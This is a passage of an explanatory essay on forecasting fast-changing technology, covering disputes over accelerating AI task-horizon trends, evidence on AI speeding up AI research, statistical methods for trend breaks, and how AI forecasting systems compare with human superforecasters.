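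The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, agreed that many curves fit the data and that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, but said it should have given the accelerating curve more weight. It gave two reasons. First, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite task horizon, because its success rate would not drop below 80% at any length, even though its abilities would be finite. The horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point to reach infinity at a finite level of computing power. Second, long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less additional progress than going from one minute to two.

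The group replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair answer if the curve is correct, but it isn't evidence for the curve. The argument from long tasks rests mostly on intuition about programming, and the argument from infinity doesn't establish when the acceleration should become noticeable, which could be at a horizon of hours or of decades.

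titotal did find a clear error. When he ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced this to a programming mistake, and correcting it delayed the median date for superhuman programming by about nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the group's own, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of an arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group defended publishing the model anyway, on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on these dates and the alternative is unaided intuition.

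Later measurements have not settled the dispute. Starting from a task horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in February 2025, plain doubling every 4.5 months gives about 2 hours by April 2026, and the accelerating curve gives about 2.6 hours, before any allowance for AI's help with research. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That is closer to the accelerating curve, but plain doubling every 3.7 months would fit it just as well, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

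The choice between the curves still has a large effect on the forecast. The AI Futures Project's revised model, released in December 2025, assumes that doublings become easier. When a reader removed that assumption, the model predicted that programming would not be fully automated until 2042.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

A better way to estimate β is to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, and that models can now handle tasks of that length. Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves, including an Anthropic report on its own productivity that, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" on social media in 2026.

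| Measure | Reported change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | under 5% to 80% | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| AI research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% (2025 models) to 64% (April 2026) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's productivity with Claude | about 4-fold | staff's own estimates |
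| Technical workers' productivity with AI | 1.4- to 2-fold | workers' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures the speed of AI progress. Lines of code are a particularly weak guide, for the same reason that coding activity was a poor guide to software releases. According to Anthropic's automation index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Over the same period, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

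METR later examined Anthropic's data and estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval that includes a full doubling, so its estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's finding. Even a true doubling wouldn't prove that β is positive. If new tools make every researcher twice as productive and nothing else changes, k doubles once and growth then continues at the new rate. To detect a positive β, researchers would have to see the growth rate keep rising as AI improves, after accounting for growth in computing power and staff.

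Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale, and multiply three quantities:

- The return to research. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power also roughly tripled, so a given percentage increase in research effort produced an equal percentage gain in efficiency. The return is 1.
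- The gain in ability from better algorithms. Extrapolating from the effect of more computing power, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5.
- The gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured well.

The acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

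Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. They think this gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would mean only 4% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a total gain of more than ninefold.

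This is reasonable evidence that the loop had not become self-sustaining on average over that period, but the result depends on which growth rates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If we use that instead of the threefold figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. However, OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

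The 9% is also an average. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come in the last four of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He gives more weight to tests based on OpenAI's real research tasks than to benchmark scores or the amount of code, and he reads the results of those tests as flat. Cunningham and colleagues also raise a possibility that fits his reading. AI might become very good at problems with quick, checkable answers, such as making existing software run faster, without becoming much better at choosing what to investigate. The resulting acceleration could be real but narrow, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

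The acceleration could also be short, because the steps that AI can't improve would eventually limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most become twice as fast. Growth might therefore accelerate for a year or two and then slow, so a positive β measured today need not last.

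Full automation could change the result, because the 2026 estimate describes people working with AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other fields. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years, because better technology in each field helped the others and higher output paid for more research. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that full automation has already happened. Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would satisfy Good's premise, but progress could still slow if each new generation were harder to build than the last.

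### What stays predictable

Construction takes time even when software improves quickly. If a large data centre takes two years to build, nearly all the new data centres that will open within the next 18 months are already under construction, and a forecaster can count them. The count puts an upper limit on new computing capacity, but less may open because projects can be cancelled. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. The count also doesn't limit what a company does with its existing machines. The company can move them from serving customers to research, and if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same building will do about five times as much useful work after 18 months.

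Power and chip supply allow rougher forecasts over a longer period. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stopped them. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. They also expect algorithms to become about 1,000 times as efficient over the decade. Together, these gains would multiply effective computing power by ten million, which averages about fivefold a year, compared with about tenfold or more recently. Even in their case for a very fast decade, this major input to AI grows more slowly than before.

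A chip shortage would limit AI more if better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If this gap is inherent to how algorithms improve, an AI that invented new methods would still have to wait for the hardware. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large machines because they expected to have them. In that case, a shortage would lead them, or their AI systems, to look for methods that need less computing power.

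Physical limits guarantee that growth will stop somewhere, but knowing this helps little in predicting when it will become too fast to follow. In the example with β = 0.25, the technology reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 4.7 years and a million times after 5.5. A forecaster who misjudged the ceiling by a factor of a thousand would misjudge the date of reaching it by only ten months, but could say almost nothing about how capable the technology would be in the end.

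The incentives of companies and governments may be more stable than the technology. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. This supports a useful forecast that many companies and governments will keep trying to advance the technology, and that those who fall behind will want to catch up, but it can't predict whether or how soon they will succeed. Other people have incentives too, including residents who oppose data centres. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos departed from its earlier hands-off policy.

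Forecasts can also change these incentives. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe a transformation is inevitable have a reason to race to be first, which makes their forecast more likely to come true. Incentives are a guide only while the same people and organisations make the decisions. If companies let AI systems set their research priorities, forecasters would need to know those systems' goals, and they could learn little about them from the companies' past behaviour.

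## Which statistical methods still work after a trend changes?

No method based on past data can predict when a trend will next break. After a break, some methods recover within a few observations, while others repeat the same error for years. The economists Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle have studied this difference mainly in economic data, where recessions and policy changes can move a series to a new level without warning. Their basic result also applies to growth rates.

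### When repeating the last value wins

Suppose a series fluctuates around a fixed mean with independent noise of variance σ², and the mean then shifts by δ. A model that keeps forecasting the old mean misses the next value by δ plus that value's noise, so its expected squared error is δ² + σ². Repeating the last value, if it was observed after the shift, removes δ but adds that value's noise to the next one's, so the expected squared error is 2σ². Repeating the last value therefore has the lower expected error when the shift is larger than σ, the typical size of the noise.

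The table gives expected squared errors in multiples of σ², and adds a forecast halfway between the two.

| Size of shift | Old mean | Last value | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| σ | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2σ | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3σ | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |

The halfway forecast is never the worst of the three, and it is the best when the shift is about as large as the noise.

These figures assume that the last observed value came after the shift. Both methods miss the shift in the period when it happens. Repeating the last value is also a poor choice after a one-off spike, such as a strike that closes factories for a month, because it carries the spike into the next forecast. With only one unusual observation, a forecaster can't tell a spike from a lasting shift. *Robust approaches to forecasting* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2015) derives the forecast errors of a family of adaptive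 methods after lasting shifts, one-off spikes and measurement errors, and applies the methods to US GDP.

An intercept correction adjusts a model to a change while keeping the rest of the model. As *Seeing into the Future* explains, the forecaster adds a recent forecast error to the model's constant term, which puts the forecast "back on track". Suppose a model predicts a town's electricity demand from the weather. A large factory closes, and demand comes in 50 megawatts below the forecast. Subtracting 50 megawatts from tomorrow's forecast allows for the closure and keeps the effect of tomorrow's weather, which a forecast that repeated today's demand would ignore.

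A model that ignores a shift in its past data may also give a forecast range too wide to be useful, because it treats the shift as ordinary noise. In one example in *Seeing into the Future*, such a model's forecast range is wider than the range of all previous observations.

### When the growth rate changes

For a growing quantity, the same comparison applies to the yearly changes in its logarithm. A forecaster can keep the old average growth rate or repeat the latest change, and the latest change is again better if the growth rate has shifted by more than σ. But the forecaster now repeats any error in the growth rate every year. Over τ years, the expected squared errors are

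- old growth rate: τσ² + τ²δ²
- latest change: τσ² + τ²σ²

If the growth rate has not changed, δ is zero and relying on the latest change makes the expected squared error 1 + τ times as large. That is twice as large for a one-year forecast and six times as large for a five-year forecast, so reacting to a single observation is much riskier over long horizons.

Averaging the forecasts from a short and a long window of data is safer. Take the earlier case in which the growth rate changed by Δ four years ago and the yearly noise has standard deviation K. The estimates of the new growth rate have these expected squared errors:

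- four-year window: 0.25K²
- twenty-year window: 0.05K² + 0.64Δ²
- average of the two: 0.10K² + 0.16Δ²

Averaging the two windows halves the long window's bias, which cuts the squared bias to a quarter, and the older data still smooth out some of the noise. The average is more accurate than either window when Δ is between 0.32K and 0.97K. For solar panels, that means the yearly price fall speeds up from about 10% to between 14% and 22%. The long window is better for smaller changes and the short one for larger changes.

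Averaging limits the damage from choosing the wrong window, but it doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Todd made forecasts halfway between the older and newer AI trends, and two of them were still much too slow.

### Which forecasts of energy costs came closer?

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested statistical models against experts. The researchers collected or constructed cost forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and compared them with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to that cost.

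The models used one of two rules. Moore's law, in this general form, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law assumes that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts costs by 20% and cumulative production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year. If production speeds up so that it doubles every two years, costs fall by almost 11% a year. This change breaks the trend that Moore's law assumes but is consistent with Wright's law. However, forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, which may be just as hard to make.

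Every method, including expert forecasts, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. According to co-author Verdolini, the likely reason is that government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The researchers also caution, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they studied one period and technologies whose costs are correlated, so the shared underestimates are weak evidence of a general bias.

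*Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which forecasts for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic, but the 2022 tournament's forecasts for green hydrogen were far too optimistic. Moving every forecast towards faster progress would therefore be a mistake, but a wider range allows for both errors.

Experts tend to make their forecast ranges too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of forecasts for 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did.

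Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. They then estimated future cost reductions from those of technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs, though a wide range overlaps more easily than a narrow one.

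Averaging one model's forecasts over several windows of data doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself may be wrong. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, reasonable models gave materially different cost projections even when they assumed the same learning rate. The models differed, for example, in whether experience with one type of equipment also lowers the cost of another.

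### Why did combining COVID-19 forecasts help?

Epidemic forecasts can be scored within weeks, much sooner than energy forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored short-term forecasts of reported US deaths over the first year and a half of the pandemic. The forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which, according to the paper, collected tens of millions of predictions from more than 80 research groups, starting in April 2020. Accuracy varied widely between models and between forecasts by the same model. The combined forecast was more consistent, and more accurate overall than any model that contributed to it.

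A combined forecast can be more accurate than the best single model's when the models err in different directions. Suppose 100 people die in each of two weeks. One model forecasts 130 and then 90, and another forecasts 80 and then 120. Their average squared errors are 500 and 400. The average of the two forecasts is 105 in both weeks, with a squared error of only 25. Combining also means the forecaster doesn't have to guess in advance which model will be most accurate.

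Combining models can't remove an error they all share, and a turning point can produce one. Suppose weekly deaths have been rising by 20% a week. If every model extends that rise but deaths start to fall by 20% a week instead, the combined forecast will be 1.5 times the actual number after one week and about five times after four. The models will also agree closely, so a range based on their disagreement will be too narrow at the turning point.

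Death forecasts have some protection against this error because deaths usually occur weeks after infection. A fall in infections can therefore signal a later fall in deaths, if forecasters can measure it in time.

### Estimating the present

Nowcasting means estimating the present from partial data. If 300 of this week's deaths have been reported so far, and normally about 60% are reported by this point, the nowcast is 300/0.6 = 500. If the share reported by this point varies between 50% and 70%, the true number is probably between about 430 and 600. Using the raw count of 300 would make deaths seem to fall every week, because the latest reports are incomplete.

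Knowing the current value can improve a forecast more than a better estimate of the growth rate. Suppose the latest complete figure is two weeks old, so a forecast for next week has to cover three weeks. The table uses the earlier formula for error variance, τ + τ²/m in multiples of K², with eight weekly changes as data.

| Forecast for | Two-week-old data | Growth rate known exactly | Present known exactly |
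|---|---|---|---|
| next week | 4.1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 10.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 weeks ahead | 38.5 | 14 | 30 |

In a forecast one week ahead, a perfect nowcast would remove almost three quarters of the error variance, while perfect knowledge of the growth rate would remove only about a quarter. At four weeks the two would reduce the error equally, and beyond that knowing the growth rate would help more. Real nowcasts are imperfect, so their advantage would end before four weeks.

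Data on AI are incomplete partly because companies test models internally before releasing them. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic was higher than Anthropic's published figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Forecasts that rely on public test scores therefore start from outdated data.

Test scores are also patchy, because few models take all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which deals with this by estimating a model's capability C and a test's difficulty D on the same scale:

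expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

α determines how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They required at least four scores per model, so they could compare models with no tests in common. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones continue the series.

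They also found a formula that converts capability into METR's task horizon. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, between METR's estimates of 2.3 hours from its original tasks and about 3.6 from its enlarged set. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon. But a single capability number doesn't capture some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on software faults and worse on a test that included images.

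### How soon could a forecaster have seen AI speed up?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines the highest index score at each point from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit is two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

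A forecaster with today's scores could have noticed a change about five months after the estimated break. The table starts from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that April, and extends the old trend of 8.3 points a year. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model and release | Index score | Old trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | 128.4 | less than 1 |
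| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 129.3 | 1 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 131.2 | 5 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 133.4 | 9 |

New record scores since then have typically been about one point from the trend line, so a gap of five was hard to dismiss as noise, and o1's score soon confirmed it. But a one-off jump would have produced the same gap as faster growth. If growth had returned to 8.3 points a year after o1, the record would have been about 148 in August 2025 and 151 that December. The actual scores were 150 and 155. It took roughly another year to tell a faster growth rate from a single jump.

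A forecaster in 2024 would have needed longer, because Ho and colleagues did not describe the index until late 2025. Epoch AI has also revised the data since its first analysis, which listed Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132 points and dated it May 2024. The later data give the May version 127 points and a September version 133. If the first entry was the September version, part of the apparent speed-up in spring happened in the autumn.

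Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend by how well they predicted later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest results, checked its predictions, mainly those up to six months ahead, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Three of the four measures had sped up, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so the researchers couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The fourth showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

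The best fit across the three measures used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for all other models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. However, the LessWrong forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that METR's faster trend seems to begin in February or March. Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than single-break methods assume. A forecaster could have adapted to the faster trend without knowing its cause, but the cause matters for judging how long the trend will last.

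The index then grew fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. By late August 2026, no model had beaten June's record, which was by then 2.5 points below the trend. Anyone who treated this as a slowdown and lowered the forecast would have made it less accurate. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, when the trend was at about 168.

METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests a newer acceleration, but adding other companies' models reduces it to 1.4-fold. METR thinks the 1.4-fold figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and was catching up, but may be too low if other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests.

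### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can combine the methods above in six steps. This example uses data available in September 2026 to forecast the highest index score on 1 January 2027.

1. **Choose the scale.** Past growth should look roughly like a straight line. Costs and task horizons usually need a logarithmic scale, while the index already grows by a similar number of points each year.
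2. **Fit several windows.** The index rose by about 11 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to June 2026, 14 from September 2024, and 15 from GPT-5 in August 2025.
3. **Combine the forecasts.** Starting from June's record of 162.5, the three rates give 168.8, 170.5 and 170.9. Their average is 170.1.
4. **Widen the range.** The three forecasts differ by only two points, but Epoch AI's 90% range for that date is 166 to 176, because a single model can land well above or below the trend. Without a published range, a forecaster can use past errors. Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicted, which means making its range about 1.4 times as wide.
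5. **Set an expiry date.** The fastest and slowest rates differ by almost 4 points a year. If a decision can tolerate a disagreement of 2 points, the forecast should expire after about six months. A change in how the index works should end it sooner.
6. **Rescore it.** Compare each forecast with the outcome and with a no-change forecast, then adjust the weights and the range.

Scoring the forecast is difficult because the index's scale has changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical model for the index on 4 November, and GPT-4's score has since moved from 126 to 122. The November score of 174 is at the upper limit of Epoch AI's 90% range for that month, but that range was based on September data from the old scale. A fair comparison would recalculate the September data on the new scale and repeat the forecast before scoring it.

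## Can crowds, markets and AI forecasters keep up?

Statistical methods need a series of past measurements, and many questions don't have one. A trend line can't show whether a parliament will pass a particular law by June, for example, so forecasters have to use judgement. The usual way to improve on one person's judgement is to combine several people's, which used to be slow and expensive. In 2026, AI systems came close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and they answer in minutes. There is much less evidence about how well they forecast several years ahead or predict the effects of a policy.

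### Why pooling judgements reduces error

Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.11. The average forecast is 70%, with a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.02 is the variance of the five forecasts, and the same relationship holds for any group:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

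The average forecast therefore can't score worse than the members do on average. Some members may still beat it, as the two most confident people did here.

Like the combined COVID-19 forecasts, pooled judgements keep any error that everyone shares. Suppose all the members underestimate a quantity by 10 units because they read the same outdated report, and each also makes an independent error of about 20 units. The expected squared error of an average of n people is

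10² + 20²/n

One person typically misses by 22 units, ten people by 12 and a hundred by just over 10, but no crowd can do better than 10. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament missed the olympiad result for the same reason.

Extreme answers affect a median less than a mean. If five people answer 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 95%, the mean is 30% and the median is 15%. Using the median helps if the last person misread the question, but hurts if they know something the others don't. Metaculus uses a median for yes-or-no questions and gives recent forecasts more weight, which matters when news quickly makes older answers obsolete. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the resulting community forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

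Groups can also favour members with good track records. Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are AI forecasting programs, and compares them with ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros. It picks a team of ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros don't answer, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions can't earn a bot its place. On a yes-or-no question, the comparison score is

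100 · ln(bot team's probability for the outcome / Pros' probability for it)

Adding weak forecasters made the team of bots worse. The top ten bots scored −0.26 relative to the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of −12 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 62% when the Pros gave it 70%.

### What prediction markets add

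In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract, and her purchases push the price up. Traders who are often right end up with more money to bet, so they have more influence on the price without anyone calculating their track records.

Markets can be only slightly more accurate than simpler methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which markets beat basic statistical models by about 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. In sports, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. That is a fair improvement, given that sports leagues try hard to keep their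 matches unpredictable.

Markets work less well when few people trade. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, skilled traders may be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before their bets correct the price. One developer said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a popular market, but that he couldn't repeat it because the AI had already made the easy profits. An obscure question offers even less profit, so few people will spend a week researching it.

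Questions that take years to resolve also tie up traders' money. Suppose the market price implies a 5% chance of an event within ten years, and a careful trader thinks the chance is 1%. She can pay 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Her expected return is about 4% over the ten years, or 0.4% a year. If a government bond pays 4% a year and the market pays no interest, she should buy the bond, and the price will stay at five times her estimate. If the question resolved in a month, her expected return for that month would be the same 4%, and she would probably make the trade.

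The price also depends on how traders expect the judge to interpret the resolution criteria. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, and traders see a 75% chance that the judge will count it, the contract is worth 45 cents. Disputes are especially likely with new technology, because events may take a form that the question's writer didn't foresee.

### How accuracy falls with distance

A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared forecasters at different horizons. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. This comparison doesn't measure how well calibrated their forecasts were.

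Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when forecasting further ahead. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points, and the lead moves randomly by about 1 point a week. Even a perfect forecaster who knew this would be less certain of the winner the further away the election was.

| Weeks until the election | Chance that the leader wins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 84% | 0.13 |
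| 64 | 69% | 0.21 |

Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so at 64 weeks even perfect knowledge of the race helps only a little. If the lead moved by 2 points a week instead of 1, the useful range would fall to a quarter, and a forecast at 16 weeks would be as uncertain as the one at 64 weeks is here. The superforecasters' 300 days therefore apply to the kinds of questions in the study, and the range could be much shorter for a fast-moving technology.

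### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It runs several copies of a model, called agents, that research the same question independently. Each agent chooses its own searches, using the results of one to decide on the next.

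The system may also split the question into parts. Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, partly because several things would all have to go right. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone has a 30% chance of developing an effective product, the product then has a 50% chance of reaching the market in time, and there is then a 50% chance that enough people use it. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they may have relied on the same public information.

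Repeating the estimate matters because individual runs are unstable. One agent may miss an important article, and another may start from the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that a simple average of the runs was hard to beat. When they asked a model to read all the forecasts and choose a final one, it gave too much weight to unusual forecasts and did worse. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for facts that could settle them.

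The last step corrects a habit of hedging. Language models often say 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Bridgewater's system uses Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each forecast:

new log-odds = a · old log-odds + b

The developers choose a and b to fit past results. If a is 2 and b is 0, the formula squares the odds, so 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. This correction would make forecasts worse if the system was already too confident. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that some systems are.

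Developers can test a change to an AI forecaster by giving it an old question and only the information available at the time. The model can start each test afresh, whereas a person would remember what happened next. But search results sometimes reveal the outcome, and it may also be in the model's training data. Metaculus therefore distrusts claims of human-level accuracy based on such tests, as *AI forecasting in 2026* explains.

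A system's instructions can also contain an assumption about the speed of change. Metaculus tells its test bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for a tournament like the one in spring 2026, in which two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. But it could lead a bot to expect too little change on a question about a technology that doubles every four months.

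### The results of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on a continuing supply of new questions. Half come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

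Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports overall scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and unmodified language models just over 61. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, so even the best forecasters were far from certain.

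AI drew level with superforecasters by July, slightly earlier than the trend in scores had suggested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended that trend and predicted parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Those forecasts haven't failed, because AI had only drawn level by July, but they now look late.

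On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 developing the winner, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and a contest with around fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

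The Pros are harder for bots to beat. Metaculus' bot team was 20 points behind them in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. But when Wilson ranked bots and Pros individually for the summer, Pros took the first four places.

### Is parity the same as equality?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, working largely alone and rarely updating their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, which makes them more accurate. The AI systems are answering different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how difficult each set was, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters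 for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment says another one-off exercise would repeat the problem.

Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions need data more than judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and it suspects that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But Good Judgment's remark that the Pros beat AI "by a large margin" is out of date because it predates the 2026 results from Metaculus.

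*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides evidence for the suspicion about copying. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so copying can't easily explain why Cassi's system matched them.

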